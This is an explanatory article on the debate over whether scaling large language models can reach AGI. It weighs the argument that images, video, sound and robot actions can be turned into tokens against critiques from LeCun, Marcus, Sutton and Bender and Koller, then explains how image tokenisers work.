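# Whether large language models can scale to AGI, and the reply that images, sound, motion and interaction can be turned into tokens

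## What the claim says and how the tokenisation reply answers it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns mainly to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all grew out of such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across the full range of their abilities. Researchers have argued for years over whether making LLMs larger will turn them into AGI. Many think it won't, including most of those who answered a survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI. Yann LeCun, who spent 12 years at Meta as its chief AI scientist and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, is among the bluntest critics. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says the industry has staked hundreds of billions on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, an idea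 he calls "complete BS."

A common reply is that "language model" is a misnomer. These networks predict tokens, and a token can stand for a patch of an image or a movement of a robot's arm as well as for a piece of a word. So the method doesn't necessarily share the shortcomings of text. The strength of this reply depends on what the sceptic is claiming and on details of the training.

### How a language model learns

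A token is one unit of the sequence that a model reads or predicts. For text, a program called a tokeniser splits the writing into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Engineers usually build this list by starting with single characters, merging the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit, and repeating until the vocabulary is as large as they want. Common words end up whole and rarer ones in parts. The tokeniser of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, split "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". Each entry in the vocabulary has an arbitrary number, and the network receives only these numbers.

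Most LLMs are transformers, a network design from 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets the computation at each position in the sequence draw on all the earlier positions, giving more weight to some than to others. What comes out at the end is a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a sequence of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T it is

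L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the average, over the sequence, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "Water boils when heated", with each word as one token, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.2 in turn. With natural logarithms the four terms are 4.61, 3.00, 1.39 and 1.61, and the loss is 2.65. If more training raises the probability of "heated" to 0.8, its term drops to 0.22 and the loss to 2.30. Researchers often report *e* raised to the power of the loss, which they call perplexity. Here it falls from about 14 to 10, which means the model's average uncertainty falls from that of a choice among 14 equally likely words to that of a choice among 10.

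The model writes in a loop called autoregression. It draws a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence and predicts again.

The tokenisation reply is based on the fact that the formula does not refer to words. The symbol xₜ is an entry number in a list, and the arithmetic would be the same if entry 5,012 stood for a patch of blue sky.

The definition above says "mainly" because developers train the model further after it has learned to predict. They use examples of instructions carried out well, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal strengthens what worked. Some sceptics object to prediction as such, and it isn't always clear whether they mean to include models with this further training.

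Scaling means making a model better by adding parameters, data and computation while leaving the method alone. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion and was the largest model with downloadable weights in July 2026. But the method has also changed somewhat, since only a quarter of Kimi K3's layers use full attention and the rest use a recurrent scheme that needs less computation. "Scaling LLMs" in 2026 therefore means something a little different from enlarging GPT-2.

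### What "LLMs can't reach AGI" can mean

There are at least three claims in that sentence, and they have quite different consequences.

- **The size claim:** a text-only model of the present design will not become AGI by getting bigger.
- **The text claim:** a transformer trained on text will not become AGI, but one trained on other modalities (other kinds of data, such as images, sound or robot movement) might.
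- **The prediction claim:** no model that only predicts tokens will become AGI, whatever the tokens stand for.

The claims get stronger going down the list. If a model trained on video and robot logs by next-token prediction became AGI, that would refute the prediction claim but not the size claim. Sceptics seldom say which claim they mean, and their statements range across the whole list.

LeCun's most quoted lines are about text. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported in November on an interview in which he said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and that systems must understand the real world. This is the text claim, and on its own it leaves other modalities open. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that at a conference in Paris in July, he said LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence.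 In the Brown lecture, he was more specific about wanting a "world model", which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows. Such a model would learn from images, video, audio and scientific data. Brown University describes these as sources that LLM developers tend to ignore, which seems inconsistent with the many LLMs since 2023 that take in pictures and sound. LeCun also objects to predicting raw video piece by piece, which moves him closer to the prediction claim. That objection is separate from his argument about text and could be wrong even if the argument about text is right.

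The position of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, is harder to classify. In an interview with Hoffmann he described LLMs as "basically approximating the function of how humans use language". He said much the same in a World Science Festival conversation, and added that it was always obvious that this would not be enough for AGI. Although these remarks are about language, adding modalities evidently doesn't satisfy him, since in 2022 he made the same kind of complaint about Gato, a system from Google's DeepMind that handled images and controlled a robot arm as well as producing text. However, his target in *Game over for pure LLMs* is "pure" LLMs, and in *Game over. AGI is not imminent* he denies only that LLMs are "the royal road" to AGI. Neither phrase excludes a system in which an LLM is one component among others. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs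 are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) he allowed that LLMs at least give people a chance to think about what a world with AGI would be like.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, defends the prediction claim most clearly. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview of September 2025, he said that LLMs mimic people, have no goal, and can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from 2026, he called LLMs "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and put fluent language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He mainly objected there that an LLM's weights (its parameters) never change while people are using it, which is true whatever modalities it handles. Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, accepted training a model in advance and objected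 only to the learning stopping afterwards. He thought that a new foundation model, trained from scratch with different learning algorithms, could go on learning, so a large network trained in advance could be part of the solution.

François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, a contest of puzzles meant to be new to the machine, is often mentioned alongside these critics. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". His remark is about where the field's effort went. Someone could agree with it and accept any of the three claims, or even think that LLMs would eventually reach AGI by a slow route.

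### The reply and its premises

The most exuberant version of the reply dates from 14 May 2022. DeepMind had just announced Gato, and a writer at The Next Web had dismissed it as a bundle of narrow models, more like a console that stores 600 games than a game that can be played 600 ways. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, answered on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He said the remaining problems were to make models bigger, safer, more efficient with computation and faster at producing output, and to give them "smarter memory", "more modalities" and "INNOVATIVE DATA". He wrote that solving those problems, rather than philosophy about symbols, "is what will deliver AGI".

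Only some of the items on that list count as scaling under the definition given earlier. Better memory is a change of method (de Freitas named S4, a network design for very long sequences, as the sort of research he had in mind), and adding modalities changes what the model learns from. In his rebuttal at the time, Marcus called the view "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but conceded that the name was not entirely fair, since de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough.

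Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the calmer version in a September 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. Karpathy found it "a bit sad and confusing" that large language models "have little to do with language". He wrote that the name is a historical accident and that "Autoregressive Transformers" would be a better one. The technology models streams of tokens statistically, and the tokens could just as well be image patches, chunks of audio, choices of action or molecules. Anyone who can reduce a problem to modelling a stream of discrete tokens (tokens from a fixed, finite list) can "throw an LLM at it".

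Karpathy's sentence is a conditional, and the post doesn't mention AGI. He should not be counted as a believer on the strength of it. Marcus, for one, put Karpathy on his October 2025 list of developments that had hurt the case for LLMs as a route to AGI. What people usually have in mind when they cite the post is a longer argument, something like this:

1. A stream of tokens can record any task: what a person sees and hears, and what the person then does.
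2. A transformer can learn to predict any stream of tokens.
3. More data, parameters and computation make the prediction better.
4. So the limits of text are not limits of the method.

Premise 1 addresses the text claim, and in a weak sense it is trivially true, because every digital recording is already a string of bytes, and a byte is a token from a vocabulary of 256. This weak sense isn't much use, though. Telephone-quality speech takes 8,000 one-byte samples a second, so a transformer reading raw bytes would have to process 8,000 tokens for two or three words. A practical tokeniser has to compress, which usually means discarding information. Whether it discards information the task needs is an engineering question that can't be settled by argument alone.

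Even if premise 1 also holds in the useful sense, it doesn't contradict the text claim, which already allows that a transformer trained on other modalities might reach AGI. Premise 1 gives a way to train such a model. So LeCun's November 2026 remark about text and Karpathy's post can both be true. Much of the public disagreement seems to come from the word "LLM", which some people use for a model of text and others for any large transformer that predicts tokens. Under the first meaning, someone giving the tokenisation reply accepts the sceptic's statement about LLMs and proposes building something else. They reject the statement only under the second meaning.

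Anyone who answers the size claim with "but we can add images and actions" has granted, at least for the sake of argument, that more text in a bigger model won't be enough. De Freitas granted it when he put more modalities on his list. Others reject the size claim, arguing that text is rich enough by itself because people have written down so much about everything else. That answer competes with the tokenisation reply, since it makes tokenising images unnecessary.

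The reply and the prediction claim conflict at premise 2. Turning interaction into tokens weakens part of Sutton's case. When Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction just is predicting what comes next and then updating on the surprise, Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, and "not what the world will give them in response". That is a fair description of training on essays, but less so of training on a robot's log, where commands alternate with camera frames and many of the tokens to predict record how the world responded. Tokenisation does not meet Sutton's other demands. A model that predicts such a log perfectly still has no goal in his sense, and its weights still stay fixed after training. The reinforcement learning that developers now add supplies a goal of sorts, and Patel raised this with him, citing models that had reached gold-medal standard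 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but held that mathematics involves computing consequences, whereas the physical world "has to be learned".

The argument depends on premise 3 more than the premise's modest wording suggests. A model can get better without becoming good enough, and the cross-entropy formula doesn't show how far the loss will fall or what a system will be able to do at that point. The loss is also an average. In a log of 10,000 tokens in which a robot picks up a glass, the few tokens that determine whether the glass breaks contribute almost nothing to L, so a model can steadily reduce its loss and still drop glasses. Marcus made a complaint of this general type in 2022. He granted that Gato could do things across modalities that no earlier system had done, but still found "moments of brilliance coupled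 with absolute discomprehension". The premise also assumes that the extra data exist. The web supplied enormous quantities of text as a by-product of people writing to each other, and it isn't clear that anything supplies records of skilled movement on that scale.

The conclusion in line 4 follows fairly easily if the premises hold, but it is much weaker than what de Freitas wrote. Even if the limits of text are not limits of the method, the method may have other limits. Concluding that "the Game is Over" requires a stronger version of premise 3, in which improvement continues to human performance on every task with data that people can actually collect. The prediction claim is that this stronger version is false. Tokenisation alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

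### How the definition of AGI moves the answer

Two people can agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about whether LLMs can reach AGI, because they can interpret "the whole range of what people can do" differently.

On a narrow reading, AGI means solving any problem that a person could solve on paper. Working only in text is then little handicap, since both the problem and the answer can be text, and the tokenisation reply adds little. The evidence for the claim on this reading has become much stronger. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that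 Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that the proof relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for Lean, which have no equivalent in medicine or business.

Those are serious objections to calling the system general, but none concerns a missing modality such as video. The point about human guidance may not apply to other results. On 6 October, OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematics, which it described as the product of an internal model. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, protested that the company had disclosed almost nothing about the procedure, and left open whether the system was "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality.

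If AGI includes physical skills such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, nursing or mending a roof, the size claim and the text claim become close to true by definition, because a text-only system can at best tell somebody else what to do. The case for scaling then depends almost entirely on the tokenisation reply, which was not needed under the previous definition. The reply must also hold for touch and movement, where premise 1 is least familiar. LeCun applies this standard when he calls present systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". Sutton goes further. He told Patel that if researchers understood a squirrel they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "a small veneer on the surface". By that measure, proving theorems is easier than matching a squirrel's physical skills.

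A third definition of AGI depends more on how a system acquires its abilities than on which abilities it has. The Next Web's writer used it against Gato in 2022, arguing that a general intelligence could learn to do new things without prior training, and comparing Gato to a console with 600 games, which can't. Under this definition, tokenising another modality is like adding games to the console. The defender's best answer is that LLMs do pick up new tasks from instructions and examples in the text they are given, with no change to their weights. Javed accepts that this happens and that it changes the model's state, but he doesn't count it as learning because the weights stay the same.

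## Arguments that text holds too little of the world

The claim that text holds too little of the world needs a reason to think that text leaves out something intelligence requires. Sceptics usually argue that text contains far less data than a child sees, that nothing in it links words to things, or that the supply of good text is shrinking. These arguments are largely independent, and tokenising other modalities wouldn't help equally with all of them.

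### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of text used to train a large model with the amount of visual data a young child receives. He repeated it in the November 2026 interview that IT之家 reported. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which he estimates is nearly all the text on the public internet, and each token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with roughly 2 megabytes a second passing through the optic nerve.

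Text: 20 to 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 0.6 to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Both come to about 100 terabytes, which is LeCun's ground for saying that text alone will never be enough.

The inputs are reasonable. Sixteen thousand hours works out at eleven waking hours a day. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues, extrapolating from recordings of guinea pig retinas, estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 1.25 megabytes, so 2 megabytes for a pair of eyes is about right. (IT之家's figure for how long a person would need to read all that text, several thousand years, is much too low. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 20 trillion words would take about 450,000 years.)

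The step from the byte totals to LeCun's conclusion is much weaker. If bytes were what mattered, equal totals would suggest that an LLM should be about as capable as a four-year-old, and nobody would expect it to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. To conclude "never", LeCun needs to show that the visual bytes contain something the text leaves out, and a comparison of quantity can't show that.

A byte count is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Uncompressed high-definition video runs at about 187 megabytes a second, and a streaming service sends a version that looks nearly the same at around 0.6, because most of each frame repeats the one before. LeCun's figure should be discounted less than this, because the retina has already compressed some of its input, with over 100 million light receptors feeding only about a million nerve fibres. Still, by his method a baby who stares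 at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much data as several thousand novels. At the other extreme, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2024 that human behaviour, from typing to playing Tetris, reflects only about 10 bits of information a second. At that rate the 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes. That total doesn't measure how much people learn from their input either, only what they do with it. LeCun's total is more than a million times larger because it counts sensory input rather than behaviour.

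LeCun could reasonably reply that learning depends on redundancy. A stream with no repeated structure contains nothing to learn, and a learner may need a thousand slightly different views of a cup to work out that the cup is one solid object.

People who are blind from birth are a harder problem for the calculation, because they receive none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data and still grow up with ordinary intelligence. Hearing can't make up the shortfall in bytes, since the nerve from each ear has only about 30,000 fibres. But blind children do handle objects, bump into furniture and find out what happens when they let go of things. Their case therefore refutes the idea that intelligence requires large amounts of visual data, but not the vaguer idea that it requires some contact with the world beyond text. Children, blind or sighted, also learn to talk from tens of millions of words rather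 than the trillions used to train LLMs, which suggests that much of the difference between a child and an LLM is in how they learn.

One could test the byte calculation by giving a machine that much data, and LeCun's former group at Meta has partly done so. Its V-JEPA 2, from 2025, uses his preferred design, a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of missing data rather than the data itself. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, it trained on over a million hours of internet video, about sixty times a four-year-old's waking life. After less than 62 further hours of robot recordings, it could pick up and place objects in laboratories it had no data from. That is an achievement, but it falls far short of what a four-year-old can do. Internet video does differ from what a child sees, because the child chooses where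 to look and sees the results of her own actions. But that difference is in the kind of data, so citing it abandons the argument from byte counts.

### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no amount of text would be enough to teach a language model meaning. They defined form as the observable marks and sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A model trained only on form has no access to what speakers intend to communicate, so it cannot learn how the two are related.

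They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict B's answers. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it congratulates her without raising suspicion. Then A writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are and can't help.

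The bear example no longer works well as a test. Bender and Koller tried it on GPT-2, whose suggestions were useless, but a current chatbot will give usable advice. They can fairly reply that the internet, unlike the cable, is full of advice about bears. But this reply lets a critic attribute any correct answer to form, so nothing a model writes could count against the argument.

The most questionable premise seems to be that form tells a learner nothing about the world. People who could see wrote most of the text, and what they saw affects which words they put together. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind adults were often unsure of the colour of particular things but largely agreed with sighted adults about which kinds of object have a consistent colour, and why. They presumably learned much of this from conversation. But they could also connect the words to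 plenty of other experience, so their case doesn't show that a text-only learner could do the same.

Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning if its text came with other data connecting it to the world, so their claim is narrower than people often assume. The opposite view, that text alone is enough, also has prominent defenders. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, trace it to a 2023 remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and say its premise is that language already contains the part of the world that matters to people.

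### What text-only models pick up about sights and sounds

Any model that predicts tokens can also compress files, because a technique called arithmetic coding stores each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. In the earlier example, the word "heated" takes 2.3 bits at a probability of 0.2 and 0.3 bits at 0.8. The average number of bits per token is the cross-entropy loss, expressed in bits.

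Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested how well text models compress data that isn't text. They cut greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels out of photographs, took equally short snippets of recorded speech, and fed the bytes to Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained on text. It shrank the images to 48.0% of their size and the speech to 21.0% (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, a standard image format, shrank the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, shrank the speech to 30.3%. These figures don't count the size of the model, which is 140 times that of each test set.

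This is weaker evidence about perception than it first appears, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a model that is good at picking up patterns from context can exploit that without any notion of what a photograph is. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia failed to compress the images and made them about twice as large. The big models probably carried over a general skill at continuing sequences. That supports premise 2 of the tokenisation reply, that a transformer can learn any stream, more than it supports the case for the octopus.

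Text models' ability to compress sound also has limits. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) compares another text model, Llama-2-7B, with FLAC on twelve collections of speech, music and other sounds. FLAC compressed eleven of them better. Llama had beaten FLAC on the speech recordings the DeepMind team used, but those were 8-bit, which is too coarse for almost any practical use. Most of the 2026 collections were 16-bit or 24-bit, though Llama also lost on two 8-bit sets of piano music. A transformer with only 90 million parameters, trained on the sounds themselves, beat Llama on all twelve collections.

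In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which bears more directly on the octopus thought experiment. It holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations (the lists of numbers they compute for each input) converge on a common model of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, text and images are both shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could infer what that world is like from either.

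To test it, researchers take n images with captions, a vision model and a separately trained language model. For each image i they list the k images that the vision model places nearest to it. They do the same with its caption in the language model, and measure how much the lists overlap:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(image i) ∩ Nₖ(caption i)| / k

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and k = 10, so chance alone would give a score of about 0.01. Koepke and colleagues reran the test and got 0.135 for a small language model and DINOv2, a Meta vision model trained on images without captions. At that score, the two lists of ten share between one and two entries on average. That is far above chance, and Huh and colleagues had found that stronger language models score higher.

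Koepke and colleagues think the overlap is real but crude. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the two models may agree on the nearest neighbour of a car because there is only one other car. With millions to choose from, the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models from the same modality stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the harder test alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement between text and images held steady when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, at 1% of its size. The models seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so the remaining disagreement probably isn't due to details the captions left out.

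Other critics have reached similar conclusions. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for the tendency of bigger networks to look more alike by chance. The growth in overall similarity then mostly vanished, but the overlap of near neighbours remained. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain such conflicts by ordering the measures of similarity from weak to strong. They argue that the hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind of agreement, but its evidence comes from one of the weaker measures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical concern that part of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation. By contrast, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that what the models share includes subtle distinctions that match human judgements, which is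 hard to explain if they share only categories.

Researchers also dispute whether the representations of stronger language models are still becoming more like those of vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models and found that overlap with vision had levelled off among recent ones when they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend returns with better captions. On detailed descriptions written by people, the correlation between a model's overlap with vision and its score on a broad knowledge exam was 0.66, against 0.46 on Wikipedia's short and noisy captions. It stayed at 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Overlap scores rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. However, they used 1,024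 pairs throughout, so their results don't answer the objection about larger collections. They also found no significant link between overlap with vision and skill at school mathematics problems. A model can apparently get much better at mathematics without its representations becoming more like those of a vision model, so proofs may be weak evidence that text is enough.

The result that is probably hardest to reconcile with the octopus argument is that images and text can be roughly matched without any paired examples. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) took the points that a vision model assigns to one set of photographs and the points that a language model assigns to captions of other photographs, and tried to align the two sets using only their shapes. They recovered a coarse match. In the best case, the combined system correctly identified which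 of ten kinds of object a picture showed 82% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Bender and Koller held that the octopus could not pick out a coconut if someone showed it one. This experiment suggests that an octopus that had also seen plenty of unlabelled objects might be able to, from the pattern of the words alone. However, the captions were written by people describing similar photographs, which must have helped a lot.

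Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a version of the hypothesis for JEPAs under idealised conditions, a result in some tension with LeCun's own arithmetic. Their JEPAs learn to give similar representations to inputs that the trainer has paired, with a penalty that stops all the representations collapsing to a single point. The proof assumes that every picture and every caption fully determines the state of the world it comes from, and that the image pairs link the same states, equally often, as the text pairs. Relabelling each picture and caption by its state then makes the two training problems identical, so they have the same solution up to a rotation, provided the solution is unique in that sense. Real captions don't meet the first assumption, because they leave most of a scene undetermined.

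In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, the choice of text pairs mattered a great deal. Two texts about one image share the scene but not the wording. Next-token prediction relates the beginning of a document to its continuation, and these share an author's style as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun think a language model uses part of its capacity on the style. The scores below measure overlap with DINOv2 on Huh and colleagues' 1,024 pairs.

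| Text model | Parameters | What it learns to relate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | A text and its next token | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | A text and its next token | 0.151 |
| Balestriero and LeCun's language model | 109 million | A text and its next token | 0.111 |
| Their JEPA, single texts | 109 million | Two masked copies of one text | 0.088 |
| Their JEPA, several texts per image | 109 million | Different texts about one image | 0.184 |

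A model with 109 million parameters thus came closer to vision than one over 600 times its size. It stays ahead even when a weaker fourth training run is included, which lowers its average to 0.168. But it is text-only in a limited sense, because an AI captioner that looks at pictures wrote two of the three texts for each image, and somebody had to know which texts belonged to the same image. In a smaller experiment, replacing the captioner's texts with a paraphrase made from text alone lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. So the small model's advantage over the big LLMs depends on knowledge the captioner got from the images. The comparison among the three small models doesn't, because they were all trained on the same texts, and it suggests that text contains more about the visible world than next-token prediction extracts. If so, part of LeCun's objection to text is really an objection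 to next-token prediction, which needs separate treatment.

Similar representations are only indirect evidence of ability. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, tested how much text-only training helps a model that is later given images. They trained language models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters on text, attached a ready-made vision encoder (a network that turns an image into tokens), and tuned the combination on questions about pictures. Models trained on more text generally answered questions about images better. They also trained sixteen models on one kind of text each. Code, mathematics and academic writing gave some of the best results on tasks such as counting and judging spatial relations, and so did writing about art and food. A little text describing what things look like was essential, but adding more soon stopped helping. Perception depended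 more on the encoder and the picture questions than on the text.

Together, these experiments seem to refute the strong reading of the octopus argument, that form contains nothing about the world for a learner to find. Text-only training gives a model the rough layout of the visible world and ways of reasoning that transfer to pictures. There is no good evidence that it supplies fine detail, such as which of two dogs looks more like a third, and Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that training better language models on more text won't supply it.

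### Whether good text is running out

A more practical complaint is that the supply of text is limited. Sutskever told a conference in December 2024 that data is the fossil fuel of AI, since there is only one internet. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues, including LeCun, call text "a lossy compression of reality". They write that high-quality text is nearly exhausted, while the visual world offers an endless supply of data.

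How close developers are to running out of text depends heavily on what counts as usable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public text written by people, adjusted for quality and for the value of training on it more than once, was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. LeCun's figure of 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which he describes as nearly all the available text, is at most a tenth of Epoch's central estimate. It is closer to the amount developers have kept after filtering, which Balestriero and LeCun put at 15 to 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Developers may still have about ten times as much text to draw on if better filtering or rewriting can make the discarded text usable, but they have already run short if most of it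 is junk.

Even a real shortage of text would limit only one way of using it. A method that learns more from each document needs fewer documents. For example, Balestriero and LeCun matched next-token prediction's overlap with vision using 42 times fewer training samples. Developers can also have models generate their own practice material in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding. Neither remedy obviously extends to subjects where checking is slow or a matter of judgement.

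Estimates of what images and video could add are even less precise. In a second report from 2024, Epoch AI guessed that they might roughly triple the data available for training by 2030. YouTube has long said that people upload more than 500 hours of video to it every minute, which comes to about 260 million hours a year. Tong and colleagues sampled their video at one frame a second. If a tokeniser does the same and uses 256 tokens for each frame, one year of uploads makes about 240 trillion tokens, not far short of Epoch AI's figure for all usable text. At 25 tokens a frame, the same videos make only 24 trillion. The count depends on the tokeniser as much as on the world, a weakness it shares with LeCun's count of bytes. Video tokens are also not a substitute for text tokens. Tong and colleagues found that vision needs much more data than language, so a large part of the new supply would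 be used for learning to see.

### What tokenising other modalities would answer

If tokenisation works, it answers the argument that models have too few bytes to learn from. YouTube receives 500 hours of video a minute, so it takes about half an hour to receive 16,000 hours, as many as a four-year-old has been awake, and a model could train on that video. LeCun would still object to predicting the data piece by piece, but the byte count doesn't support that objection. Tokenisation would also ease the shortage of training data, at least for skills that people can see or hear in a recording. It would help much less with subjects like law or mathematics, where most of what there is to learn is already in writing.

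Turning other kinds of data into tokens only partly answers the grounding objection. Bender and Koller allowed that other data could connect words to the world, and captioned images are an obvious candidate. A sceptic can reply that image tokens are just more form, a second set of patterns for the octopus in their thought experiment to correlate with the first. That correlation may be enough for many purposes, since it would let the octopus recognise a coconut. A speaker's intent is harder to learn, because no camera records it directly. Recordings of action would help more than pictures here. An octopus with a camera on the island could learn what bears and sticks look like, but to learn whether its advice was good, it would have to see what happened after islander A followed it.

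## Turning images, video and sound into tokens

Text is unusually easy to tokenise, because writing already consists of discrete symbols and a program can recover the exact text from the tokens. Photographs and recordings have no such symbols, so engineers have to invent the units, and most of their methods lose part of the original. Premise 1 of the tokenisation reply, that a stream of tokens can record any task, therefore depends on how much these methods lose and how many tokens they need.

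### Patches

The simplest way to divide an image into tokens is to cut it into squares. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, describes a typical arrangement. The researchers scale an image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. Each patch consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A small network converts these into a list of 2,048 numbers, the same length as the list the transformer looks up for each text token using its entry number. The patches then join the sequence row by row, with text before or after them.

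Developers often run the image through a ready-made vision encoder first. The Meta and Oxford group uses SigLIP 2 by default, which is a network trained on captioned images. It also turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 tokens, but each token reflects what the patch shows as well as its colours.

Either way, the result is a continuous token, a list of real numbers that isn't drawn from a fixed vocabulary. This is enough for a model that takes images as input but doesn't generate them. To answer a question about a photograph, a chatbot takes in the 256 lists and then predicts words, and the training loss covers only the words.

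The difficulty comes when the model has to produce images or learn by predicting them. Cross-entropy requires a probability for every entry in a vocabulary. Each of a patch's 588 numbers can take 256 values, so the patch can take 256⁵⁸⁸ forms, a number with more than 1,400 digits. No network can output that many probabilities. A designer can cut the possibilities down to a manageable list or use a different loss for images.

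### Rounding to a codebook

The standard way to get a manageable list comes from DeepMind, where van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced a tokeniser with three parts. An encoder turns each region of the image into a vector z, a short list of numbers. A codebook holds K vectors e₁, …, e_K, and the tokeniser replaces z with the nearest one:

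k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖

The number k is the token. A decoder looks up e_k for every region and rebuilds the picture from those vectors. This method is called vector quantisation. It works like rounding, but it rounds a whole list of numbers at once and learns which values to round to.

The encoder, codebook and decoder learn together by minimising

L = −log p(x | e_k) + ‖sg[z] − e_k‖² + β ‖z − sg[e_k]‖²

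where x is the original image and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term is small when the decoder's picture resembles the original. The second moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the third moves the encoder's output towards the entry, so that the encoder doesn't drift away from its own codebook. The DeepMind group set β to 0.25 and found that anything from 0.1 to 2 worked about as well.

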